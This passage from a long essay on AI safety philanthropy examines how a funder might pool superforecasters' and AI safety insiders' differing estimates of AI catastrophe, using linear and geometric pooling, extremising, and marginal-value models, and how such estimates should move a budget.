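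The 0.88% has problems too. It is for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, a different event from the doom in the writer's own estimate. The survey also asked for forecasts under particular speeds of AI progress, and 0.88% is close to the experts' 1% for slow progress, so it may not be an overall estimate. This turns out to matter little. Replacing it with 5%, the experts' figure for rapid progress, would raise the result only to 19.9%. In a plain average the higher estimate dominates, and the weight on the writer's own view decides almost everything. (Other ways of averaging behave very differently, as the next section explains.)

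A foundation could change its official risk estimate fivefold without learning anything new about AI, merely by changing how much weight it gives outsiders' views. It would do better to write down that weight and its reasons before seeing how the resulting estimate would affect its budget.

### Deferring without asking grantees to defer

A funder that defers still has good reason to want the people it pays to form their own views. If everyone adopts the average opinion, nobody contributes anything new to it. A reader of Lewis's essay reports simulations in which people guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, because early errors carried over into later guesses.

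People who defer to each other can also count the same opinion twice. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, and Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. Their average is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after talking to Adam, Charlie will average 80%, 60% and his own 40% and get 60%, because he counts Adam's view once directly and again through Beatrice.

Lewis recommends that people keep two estimates, one based on how things look to them and another that allows for everyone else's opinion. They should normally publish the first and act on the second. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in public but says that anyone with a dictator's power should carry out the consensus policy.

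A funder is closer to the dictator's position than a researcher is. It can ask applicants for their own estimates of the risk, before any adjustment for what colleagues or superforecasters think, and make those adjustments itself. It should also tell applicants that an estimate far from its own won't hurt their application. Otherwise they will report what they guess the funder believes, and the funder will be deferring to its own view.

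## Combining two estimates into one

Once a funder has decided how much weight each group deserves, it can combine their probabilities into one. (A later section discusses the option of not combining them.) Most people would take the average, but there is more than one way to do that. For estimates as far apart as those in the 2023 study, two standard methods give answers that differ by a factor of six.

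### Two formulas

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. For two estimates p₁ and p₂, with weights w and 1 − w,

linear pool = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂.

The geometric pool averages the odds instead. With o₁ and o₂ as the odds that correspond to the two estimates,

pooled odds = o₁^w × o₂^(1 − w),

geometric pool = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of the two odds. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

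In the 2023 study, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The linear pool, which here is the equally weighted average of the two probabilities, is about 10.1%. The geometric pool is the square root of the product of the two odds, 0.0012 and 0.25. That gives odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. For the 2022 tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%, the linear pool is 1.7% and the geometric pool is 1.1%.

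| Weight on the higher estimate | 0.12% and 20%, linear | 0.12% and 20%, geometric | 0.38% and 3%, linear | 0.38% and 3%, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.20% | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% | 1.0% | 0.64% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of weights, though funders are more likely to argue about the weights. Raising the concerned group's weight from 50% to 60% moves the linear pool of the 2023 medians from 10.1% to 12.0%. Keeping equal weights but switching to the geometric pool gives 1.7%. To get 1.7% from the linear pool, a funder would have to cut the concerned group's weight to 8%.

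The forum writer from the previous section, who reached 17.42% with a linear pool, would have reached 4.9% with a geometric pool and the same weights. Replacing the superforecasters' 0.88% with 5% raised the writer's linear pool only to 19.9%, but it would raise the geometric pool to 13.1%. Lowering an already low estimate by another factor of ten barely changes a linear pool but substantially lowers a geometric one.

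### What each formula assumes

The linear pool is right for someone who believes that one of the groups has a sound model of the risk, but who doesn't know which group it is. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the formula on these grounds. Each group's weight is the probability that its model is the right one. With equal weights, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, so the combined estimate is 10.1%.

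The geometric pool suits people who have read the same evidence with some random error. If one of them overstates its strength by a factor of ten and another understates it by the same factor, averaging the logarithms of their odds cancels both errors. A commenter on the post simulated a related case where experts follow the same stream of news and each stops at a random moment. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. The geometric pool, which is more sensitive to extreme forecasts, beat the linear pool across a wide range of settings.

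Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, also recommend the geometric pool for people who share their information but interpret it differently. They think the linear pool can be defended as a fair way to represent a group, but not as a way to follow the evidence. That seems too strong, because if a funder is unsure which of two models is right, and the estimates themselves don't help it decide, its beliefs imply the linear pool.

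The linear pool's assumption looks closer to the truth for the disagreement between superforecasters and AI safety insiders. Random errors should shrink when people compare notes, but the two groups did so for eight weeks in the 2023 study and the gap barely narrowed. Random error is a more plausible explanation for disagreement within a group, because how people are asked for a very small probability can change their answers enormously. A funder could therefore reasonably use a geometric pool or a median within each group, then combine the two results with a linear pool.

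### What each formula keeps and loses

Statisticians have long compared such formulas by listing the properties a good one should have. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed the early work. No formula has all of these properties, and the linear and geometric pools differ on two of them.

The first is marginalisation, which means that the pooled probability of an event doesn't change when people also give probabilities for its parts. The linear pool has this property, but the geometric pool doesn't. Suppose the sceptics' 0.12% consists of 0.02% for an AI takeover and 0.10% for other catastrophes, and the concerned group's 20% consists of 12% and 8%. Pooling the odds for each part separately gives 0.52% and 0.92%, which add up to 1.44%, whereas the geometric pool for catastrophe as a whole was 1.70%. The usual remedy is to pool the probabilities of all the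 outcomes, including no catastrophe, and rescale the results to add up to 100%, but the total for catastrophe is then 1.53%, which is still below 1.70%.

With that version of the geometric pool, splitting catastrophe into more kinds can lower the pooled risk but never raise it. So a funder could lower its official estimate just by asking for a finer breakdown. Dietrich and List cite protection against this sort of manipulation as an argument for the linear pool.

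The geometric pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If everyone learns the same evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as pooling before updating. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* shows that, under certain technical conditions, the geometric pool is the only formula with this property.

The linear pool fails this test in the earlier example, where tenfold evidence for a catastrophe moved the sceptics to 1.2% and the concerned group to 71%. Averaging these new estimates gives 36%, but averaging the old estimates first, which gives 10.1%, and then updating on the evidence gives 53%. The geometric pool gives 15% in either order.

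Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, argue that this failure is less serious than it looks. They imagine two equally good judges of horse races, one of whom thinks a horse probably won yesterday while the other thinks it probably lost. When the newspaper reports that it won, the first judge has earned more weight. A theorem by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gives the adjustment:

new weight = w × P₁(E) / [w × P₁(E) + (1 − w) × P₂(E)],

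where P₁(E) and P₂(E) are the probabilities that the two people had given to the evidence. In the example above, the concerned group had thought the evidence about 2.8 times as likely as the sceptics had, so the weights move from 50:50 to 73:27 in its favour. With those weights the updated estimates average 53%, and the conflict disappears. A funder who uses a linear pool must therefore revise its weights as news comes in, and shouldn't write fixed ones into its policy.

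### Treating forecasts as data

A decision maker can also treat each forecast as evidence and apply Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of the programme officer. This is the correct method in principle, but the number of judgments it requires grows quickly. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that someone with two advisors and two yes-or-no questions could face more than 300,000 combinations of answers, even if the advisors give probabilities only in multiples of 0.1.

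They propose a shortcut called Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". It assumes that someone's chance of reporting a probability q is proportional to q if the event is going to happen, and to 1 − q if it isn't. If the advisors' evidence is also independent, the decision maker only has to multiply the odds:

new odds = o₁ × o₂.

In one of their examples, taken from Christensen, two doctors independently check a drug dose. One is 97% confident that it is right and the other is 96% confident. Because the two checks agree, both doctors should become more confident, but any average would make the first doctor less confident. Upco gives a combined confidence of more than 99.8%.

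For extinction the same rule gives strange results. It combines the tournament's 0.38% and 3% into 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,500, far below what either group believes. This happens because Upco takes 50% as the starting point, so that any forecast below 50% counts as evidence of safety. Easwaran and colleagues offer a correction for people who share background knowledge. In their example, friends in Southern California know that 80% of days are sunny, so a forecast of 80% tells them nothing new. The correction is to divide by the odds of the shared starting point, o_d:

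new odds = o₁ × o₂ / o_d.

| Shared starting point | Result for 0.12% and 20% | Result for 0.38% and 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% | 0.012% |
| 5% | 0.57% | 0.22% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 10.5% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the starting point, which is what the two groups disagree about. A funder who treats forecasts as data still has to choose a starting point.

A funder also has to judge how independent the groups' evidence is. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each person's odds to a power below one when their opinions overlap. If the power is one half for each of two groups and the starting point is 50%, the result is the geometric pool. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two people who watch different tosses of the same coin. One sees 20 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 80 in 200. Multiplying their probabilities for each possible bias of the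 coin counts all 300 tosses, while the geometric pool treats them as 50 heads in 150, which discards half the evidence. This is a mistake when the tosses are separate, but sensible when two groups have read mostly the same essays.

Bayes' rule doesn't always lead to multiplying the estimates. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) derives a linear pool for a decision maker who has specified only what forecasts to expect on average and wants a formula that meets a consistency condition. It derives a product formula when the experts' forecasts are independent given the truth.

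### Why extremising lowers small probabilities

Some forecasters pool the odds and then raise the result to a power d greater than one. This is called extremising, because it pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. The idea is that each forecaster is rightly cautious because they have only part of the available information, while the group as a whole has enough to justify a more extreme probability.

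One common rule sets d according to the number of forecasts, and for two forecasts d is about 1.3. This lowers the geometric pool of the tournament's medians from 1.1% to 0.29%, which is below even the superforecasters' 0.38%. It lowers the pool of the 2023 medians from 1.7% to 0.53%. With d = 2, extremising two equally weighted forecasts is the same as multiplying their odds, which lowers the results to those in the first row of the table above.

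The argument for extremising supports moving the combined estimate away from the forecasters' starting probability, which needn't be 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who each collect independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event, and their combined estimate should be 10%. But if they started at 10%, both found evidence for it, and their combined estimate should be 50%. Superforecasters are in the second position if they began near zero, because no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and the arguments then raised their estimate to 0.38%. A funder shouldn't follow the usual practice of extremising away from 50% for a forecast of catastrophe unless it believes the forecasters started there.

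### What a median hides

The figures pooled so far are medians, which already leave out much of the variation between individual estimates. If 90 people in a group of 100 put the risk at 0.1% and the other ten put it at 20%, the median is 0.1%, the geometric pool is 0.17% and the linear pool is 2.1%. If those ten raised their estimates to 90%, the linear pool would rise to 9.1% and the median would stay at 0.1%.

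Whether that is a fault depends on why the ten disagree. A commenter on the forum post described nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. Their average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who believed it would spend far too much on tickets. Another commenter replied with the example of ten people estimating the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them say about 1 in 100 million, based on the sequence's length. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both, and a funder has to find out what the unusual members know.

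When the 2023 sceptics' estimate is pooled with the concerned group's 20%, using the sceptics' mean of 0.46% instead of their median raises the linear pool only from 10.1% to 10.2% but nearly doubles the geometric pool, from 1.7% to 3.3%.

Some superforecasters in the tournament gave exactly zero for extinction from AI, and a single zero makes a geometric pool zero, whatever the other answers are. An analyst has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice of that number can change the result a lot.

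### A parallel from discount rates

Economists face a similar problem with the social discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a government marks down future benefits. One economist might recommend 1% and another 7%. A benefit worth $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and about $1,150 at 7%.

If the two disagree about what present people owe to future ones, their opinions are moral judgments rather than measurements, and a government that wants to respect both might average the two dollar values. The average is about $185,000, which is equivalent to using a single rate of only 1.7%. But if both are forecasting the same future interest rate, each forecast is an imperfect estimate of one quantity, and 4% is probably a better forecast than either. At 4%, the benefit is worth about $20,000.

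*Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2015) applies this distinction to the economist Martin Weitzman's survey of experts. It finds that the social cost of carbon (the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide) is three times as high when the answers are treated as ethical judgments as when they are treated as forecasts. If the answers are forecasts, each additional expert adds information about the true discount rate, so the uncertainty shrinks.

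The dispute over AI is mostly about facts, but in one respect it is more like the ethical disagreement than the forecasts. Polling another hundred superforecasters would mainly give a funder a more exact picture of what superforecasters think. It would do little to settle whether their way of reasoning suits the question, and the same is true of polling another hundred insiders. This is another reason to average across the two groups with a linear pool.

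### When the funder needs an expected loss

Expected loss rises in direct proportion to the probability, and this is the main argument for the linear pool. Take the invented grant from the first section, which removes a thousandth of the risk, and count every existential catastrophe as the death of eight billion people. On the sceptics' figure the grant saves 9,600 lives in expectation, and on the concerned group's it saves 1.6 million. A funder who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should expect about 805,000, which is what the linear pool gives. The geometric pool gives 136,000, so using it would undervalue the grant sixfold by the funder's own beliefs. (The budget needn't change by the same factor, for reasons that belong to the next section.)

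Elkin and Pettigrew also argue for the plain average on grounds of accuracy. If error is measured as the squared distance between a forecast and the truth, the plain average always has a smaller error than a randomly picked forecast has on average, as long as the forecasts differ. No other formula guarantees this. If the catastrophe happens, the plain average of the 2023 medians has an error of 0.81, compared with 0.82 on average for a randomly picked median and 0.97 for the geometric pool. If it doesn't happen, the geometric pool has the smallest error, but all three errors are at most 0.02.

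The linear pool also has a formal defect, which Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge. Someone with no view of her own might want to adopt either expert's figure if she heard only that one, and the average if she heard both. If she thinks the experts might disagree, no coherent set of beliefs allows this. There is also some practical evidence against the linear pool. One commenter on the forum post reported that medians and averages of log odds had far outperformed averages of probabilities in the cases he cared about, and cited the forecasting platform Metaculus in support. But this evidence comes from questions that have resolved, and a formula can do well on hundreds of them and still do badly on a rare disaster that none of them covers.

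The bigger worry for a funder is that one high estimate can easily dominate the average. In the 2023 example, the concerned group's estimate contributes ten of the 10.1 percentage points. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the average would still be 10.0%. Anyone whose estimate is included can therefore change a funder's budget by giving a large enough number, whether or not there is any basis for it.

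A geometric pool reduces the high estimate's influence by a fixed formula, whether or not that estimate is well founded. It is better to keep the linear pool and set each group's weight to the probability that its way of thinking about the risk is right. Equal weights assume that the concerned group is as likely to be right as the sceptics, so they are not a neutral default. A board that gives the concerned group a one-in-five chance of being right should use a combined risk estimate of about 4%, or about 1% if it gives the group one chance in twenty.

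## How far a changed estimate should move a budget

A funder that moves from the concerned group's 20% to the 10.1% from a linear pool has roughly halved its estimate of the risk, but it doesn't necessarily need to halve its AI safety budget. The right change depends on how much risk the money removes, how quickly the best opportunities run out, and how much the estimate influenced the budget to begin with.

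### What the next dollar buys

The value of the next dollar is the product of three numbers:

marginal value = p × f × S.

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, f is the fraction of that risk that the dollar removes, and S is the stakes, meaning how much a catastrophe would destroy. The amount of risk removed is p times f, and it matters far more to a funder than the level of the risk. Suppose $10 million would remove either one hundred-thousandth of a 10% risk or one hundredth of a 0.1% risk. Spending it on the smaller risk would do ten times as much good.

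If f and S stay fixed, halving p halves the value of the grant. But people who disagree about p often disagree about f too, because both numbers depend on how they think a catastrophe would happen. Suppose a sceptic's 0.12% is the chance that several failures all happen in a row. A grant that reliably prevents one of them removes the whole risk. Suppose a concerned person sees five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, for a total of about 22.6%. A grant that closes one route leaves 18.5%, removing only about a fifth of the risk. The concerned person's estimate of the risk is almost 190 times the sceptic's, but the benefit they expect from their grant is only 34 times what the sceptic expects from theirs.

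The difference in f can also widen the gap. Someone who expects companies and governments to contain failures as they arise will probably expect them to do so without the grant. A funder that adopts a group's probability should therefore also ask that group how much of the risk a typical grant would remove.

At very high probabilities, a higher estimate can even be a reason to spend less. If a grant lowers the odds of catastrophe by a small fixed percentage, the risk it removes is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. This is largest at 50%, so a funder that raised its estimate from 50% to 90% should value the grant about 64% less.

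People can give a high estimate of a risk without wanting more spent on it. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25%, but they leaned slightly towards giving fewer resources to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). They wanted more for the risk that people use AI to seize power (+0.78). One critic pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed total and others a growing one, so the small negative score is weak evidence.

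### How much of the future to count

The stakes depend heavily on whether a funder counts people who don't exist yet. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with lives of eighty years, extinction would prevent about 100 trillion lives, 12,500 times the number of people alive today. A funder who counts those lives could rate an AI safety grant above any health programme, even at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

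The philosopher David Thorstad argues that such figures are far too high. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who survive this century must also survive every later one. In his simplest model, each century is worth v and carries the same risk r. The expected value of everything that follows if humanity survives this century is then

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r.

A grant that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

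r × f × v/r = f × v.

If AI were the only danger and each group expected its own estimate to hold in every century, both groups should put the same value on removing a tenth of this century's risk. The reduction is more likely to prevent a catastrophe under the higher estimate, but survival would then secure proportionally fewer centuries. On average, it would secure about five more at a risk of 20% per century, compared with about 830 at 0.12%.

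The probability matters again if the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, survival is worth 10,000 centuries, and the grant is worth 2,000 × f × v at 20% and 12 × f × v at 0.12%. These values again differ by the full ratio between the estimates. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a steep and lasting fall. He adds in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) that well-known estimates treat a grant as lowering risk across the whole future instead of one century, leave out other dangers, and assume a very large population even though birth rates are falling.

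A constant risk seems a poor model of AI if most of the danger comes when systems more capable than people first arrive. But other technologies may bring their own dangers, so Thorstad's objection still counts against multiplying a grant's value by trillions of future lives. A funder that counts only people now alive avoids most of this dispute, and for that funder the probability keeps its full weight.

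### Splitting a budget between two causes

If a lower risk estimate reduces the value of every AI safety grant by the same proportion, the budget need not shrink by that much. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes the standard rule of moving money towards the cause where the next dollar does more good, until it would do equal good in either cause. In her example, a funder that wants to save children's lives starts with malaria in Africa, where prevention is cheap. It turns to childhood cancer in rich countries only when the next dollar for malaria would save no more lives than a dollar for cancer.

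Suppose a funder spends x on AI safety and y on another cause, and the marginal value of each falls as spending to the power −η. The two marginal values are

AI safety: a × p × x^(−η)

Other cause: b × y^(−η)

where a and b are constants. Setting them equal gives

x/y = (a × p / b)^(1/η).

The ratio of the two budgets therefore varies as p^(1/η). When η is large, the best opportunities run out quickly, so a changed estimate has little effect on the budget. When η is small, many opportunities are nearly equal in value, so a modest change in the estimate can move a lot of money.

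*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this power law from the spread of available grants. Suppose the total cost of all grants worth more than q per dollar is proportional to q^(−α). A funder that makes the best grants first will have spent that total when its next grant is worth q per dollar, so q is proportional to spending to the power −1/α. This gives η = 1/α. The formula assumes that the funder can rank its grants correctly, which is optimistic.

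Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, used η = 0.375 in 2021 for the health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which means that doubling the money lowers the value of the next dollar by only 23%. The foundation expected research and advocacy to be closer to η = 1, where doubling the money halves it. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) predicts the same pattern for fields made up of many dissimilar problems, such as research and lobbying. Most AI safety work is of this kind.

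The table shows what happens to a funder that gives AI safety 40% of its budget at a risk estimate of 20% and then adopts one of three lower estimates: the linear pool, the geometric pool or the sceptics' median.

| How marginal value falls | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375 for both causes | 40% | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| η = 1 for AI safety, 0.375 for the other cause | 40% | 22% | 4% | 0.3% |
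| η = 1 for both causes | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0.4% |
| η = 2 for both causes | 40% | 32% | 16% | 5% |

With η = 1, an estimate of 10.1% lowers the ratio from 0.667 (40 to 60) to 0.337, which gives AI safety about 25% of the budget. With η = 2, the ratio falls only by the square root of the change, to 0.474, and AI safety gets 32%. The second row is probably the most realistic for a funder choosing between AI safety and global health. An η of 2 would suit a small field with few good projects and nobody to start more.

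How far the budget should move also depends on the starting share. A funder that counts trillions of future people might give AI safety 99.9% of its money at an estimate of 20%. With η = 1, it would still give 86% if it adopted the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

Recent decisions about GiveWell show how strongly a budget can respond when η is small. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the foundation halved its funding bar for global health, the minimum good that a dollar must do, and raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, a 5.7-fold increase. Halving the bar should multiply spending by 6.3 if η = 0.375, but only by 2 if η = 1. The actual increase is close to 6.3 partly by luck, since the 0.375 describes GiveWell's spending as a whole and the foundation calls the increase a one-off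 surge. But the reverse happened in 2023, when Berger and Oehlsen announced a bar almost twice as high and cut the yearly allocation from $350 million to $100 million.

Some writers think splitting a budget is rarely right. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* argues that if one cause is a thousand times better than another, its marginal value would have to fall a thousandfold before the other deserved any money. The formula leads to much the same conclusion, because with η = 1 the better cause would get a thousand times as much. Both causes get a substantial share only when they are fairly close in value.

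None of these shares is precise to the nearest percentage point. Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that its own bar, or the rough calculations it compared with the bar, were correct to within a factor of two. Moving from 20% to 10.1% changes the value of a grant by about that much, so a funder could reasonably treat that change as noise, but not a move from 20% to 1.7%.

### What AI safety grants cost per unit of risk

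A funder also needs to estimate f, and the evidence for it is poor. Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. Michael Dickens, who writes about charity evaluation, replied that nobody could estimate their effect on extinction with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He thought rough estimates were possible, but that readers would disagree about the inputs, and different inputs would give very different results. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy added that the field changes too fast. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years, while an AI research programme can go out of fashion within a few years.

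In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) made one of the few estimates of what it costs to lower existential risk, using work he had done some years earlier. He assumed that the AI safety community had between 300 and 10,000 members, that each had worked for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that together they had lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. Dividing the cost by the reduction in risk gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), with a median of about $27 million.

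With eight billion people alive, removing one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Sempere's range is therefore about $2 to $1,600 per life saved, with a median of $33. GiveWell's top charities prevent a death for around $5,000, according to Berger and Oehlsen. If Sempere's median is right for a funder who puts the risk at 20%, and each dollar removes the same fraction of the risk whatever its size, lower risk estimates raise the cost per life saved as follows.

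| Estimate of the risk | Cost per basis point | Cost per life saved, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $27 million | $33 |
| 10.1% | $53 million | $66 |
| 1.7% | $314 million | $390 |
| 0.12% | $4.5 billion | $5,600 |

If a funder counts only people now alive, AI safety would still be more cost-effective than GiveWell's charities at either pooled estimate, but not quite at the sceptics' own figure. The margin may be smaller than it looks, because Sempere guessed the most important input, which is how much risk the community had removed. He accepts that the community's effect could even be harmful if its warnings drew more companies into building AI. His figure is also an average over past work, while a funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. If the next dollar achieves a tenth as much as the average one, the cost per life at the 1.7% estimate rises to $3,900, which is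 only slightly better than GiveWell's charities.

In another published illustration, the research organisation Rethink Priorities assumes that a hypothetical project costing $8 billion to $20 billion would lower existential risk by 0.6%. Sempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but the correct figures are $133 million to $333 million. An error this large could pass unnoticed, which suggests that people can do little to check these numbers by intuition.

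Sempere also warns against confusing what a basis point is worth with what a funder should pay for it. Good headphones might be worth $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that when he can buy them for under $500. Open Philanthropy once used a value of about $20 billion per basis point to compare work on existential risk with global health. That value doesn't justify approving an AI safety grant at $10 billion per basis point if other grants cost $100 million per basis point.

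Figures for total spending are firmer. The table in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists donations totaling about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total. The 2025 total is based largely on published grants, though it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. The 2026 total includes targets and guesses, such as $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its AI safety grantees. Both totals leave out most government money and all of AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

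If η is 1 and the supply of good projects hasn't grown, tripling the field's spending in a year cuts the value of the next dollar to about a third. That is a bigger change than lowering the risk estimate from 20% to 10.1% would make. The supply probably has grown, because more capable AI gives researchers more to study and has attracted more people to the field. Even so, a board that debates the probability for months without considering how crowded the field has become may be neglecting the more important number.

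### When the budget should stay where it is

The calculations so far assume that the funder based its budget on its estimate of the risk and had already spent each dollar where it did the most good. Often neither is true, and funders have five common reasons for leaving a budget alone when the estimate falls.

Specialists' estimates of the risk don't appear to have driven Coefficient Giving's increase in AI safety funding. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. It attributes the increase to the prospect of powerful AI arriving sooner and a possible wave of new donors, and doesn't cite a probability of catastrophe. Superforecasters also now expect AGI sooner than they used to, so giving their views more weight wouldn't remove the first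 reason for the increase.

But the early arrival of AI justifies spending on safety only if AI is dangerous enough, so this justification still depends on a probability, even if nobody wrote it down. A board can ask what estimate would have led it to choose half the budget. If no estimate would have, the superforecasters' figure is no reason to cut, but the board still needs another justification for the amount it spends.

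**The work clears the funding bar by more than the estimate fell.** A grant worth thirty times the bar is still worth making after a twelvefold fall in the estimate. Berger and Oehlsen make the same point about changes in the bar, which mostly affect grants that were close to it. This is a good reason to keep a particular grant, but a poor reason to keep a whole portfolio unchanged. A funder that has balanced its causes at the margin has kept making AI safety grants until the last one only just cleared the bar, so any fall in the estimate puts some of them below it. With η = 1, half the money goes to grants worth less than twice the bar. Halving the estimate therefore puts about half the spending below the bar, and a twelvefold fall puts over 90% of it below.

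Manifund lists several funds that give only to AI safety. Such a fund can't move money to malaria, whatever its managers believe about the risk, but it can choose between kinds of AI safety work. A lower estimate of extinction risk might favour projects that also prevent smaller disasters. The fund could also spend more slowly, though Coefficient Giving argues that money helps organisations more today than it would in two years, because they need time to hire and expand. The restriction doesn't apply to the fund's donors, who can give their next contribution to something else.

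How far a changed estimate should move a budget depends on how much other funders give. A donor with $100,000 can't noticeably change the value of the next dollar in a field that spends over a billion. It should give everything to whichever cause would use the next dollar better, so a changed estimate should move either all of its money or none. For a medium-sized funder, other donors' money usually makes the budget more sensitive to the estimate. Suppose a funder gives $40 million to a field where others give $60 million, and thinks the $100 million total is right if the risk is 20%. If its estimate falls to 10.1%, the right total is about $50 million, assuming η = 1 and a fixed bar. The others already give more than that, so the funder should give nothing.

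Grantees can't rely on other donors to replace all the money after a cut, though the cut would make no difference to the field if they did. A comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. According to the reply, some grantees want money from a wider range of funders, which is scarcer, and staff can't investigate every new funding gap. Coefficient Giving can't justify a cut by expecting other donors to replace the money, since it supplies more than half of the field's expected donations.

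The organisers of the February 2026 summit reported broad agreement among the safety leaders who attended that talent, rather than money, limits the field. They based this on attendees' memos, and the survey had no question about it. If they are right, a funder may be spending less than it would like, and its preferred budget can fall a long way before it has to cut its actual spending. Suppose a foundation would spend $800 million at a risk estimate of 20%, but its staff can find good uses for only $300 million. With η = 1 and a fixed bar, its preferred budget at 10.1% is about $400 million, so its spending shouldn't change. At 1.7% its preferred budget is $68 million, so it should cut spending deeply.

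There is good evidence that this kind of slack existed in 2026. The recruitment post estimated that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving still described staff time as its main constraint in September. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models a future in which donors want to give $6.8 billion a year from 2028 but the field can responsibly use only $0.9 billion. That limit looks too low, because donors already expect to give about twice as much in 2026, though some of that money may not be used well.

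Money can also partly fix the shortage of talent. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Higher salaries can attract experienced people too. According to the reply to the comment about the five organisations, gaps are also left unfilled because some extra spending would do good but not enough to clear the bar for funding. Neither money nor staff time is in short supply for those grants, and a lower estimate of the risk would push them further below the bar.

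A board can tell which situation it is in by asking its staff what they would do with another $10 million and as many colleagues as they needed. If they have a list of grants well above the funding bar, the budget can probably stay the same after a moderate fall in the estimate. If their best idea is about as good as the last grant they made, the budget is already balanced and should shrink when the estimate falls.

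## Decision rules for when no single probability can be agreed

The budget calculations so far all used a single estimate of the risk, which required weighting each group's view. A board may never agree on those weights. One trustee might think the AI safety insiders have a 2% chance of being right while another thinks they have a 90% chance, and no evidence available in 2026 would settle the disagreement. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without an agreed probability, but these rules can lead to opposite decisions.

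### Keeping the whole range

A board can keep every probability that its members find reasonable instead of averaging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one precise probability. When new evidence arrives, each committee member updates by Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities form the new set.

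One reason to keep the set of probabilities is that an average hides how much evidence lies behind it. Most people would give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to an untossed coin of unknown bias. Likewise, an estimate of 10.1% looks the same whether it comes from a long record of similar cases or from averaging one group's 0.12% with another's 20%. Defenders of single probabilities correctly reply that the difference shows in how quickly new evidence would change the estimate, but a board that looks only at the average won't see that difference.

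Averaging can also make events look correlated when everybody considers them independent. Suppose one group gives a 1% chance to an AI catastrophe and 1% to a catastrophic pandemic, while another gives 20% to each, and both groups think the two events are independent. The averaged probability of each event is 10.5%. Multiplying those averages gives a 1.1% chance of both events, but averaging the groups' own figures for both (0.01% and 4%) gives 2.0%. The higher figure makes sense for one person who is unsure which group to believe, since a pandemic would be evidence for the more pessimistic group, but neither group thinks the events are correlated.

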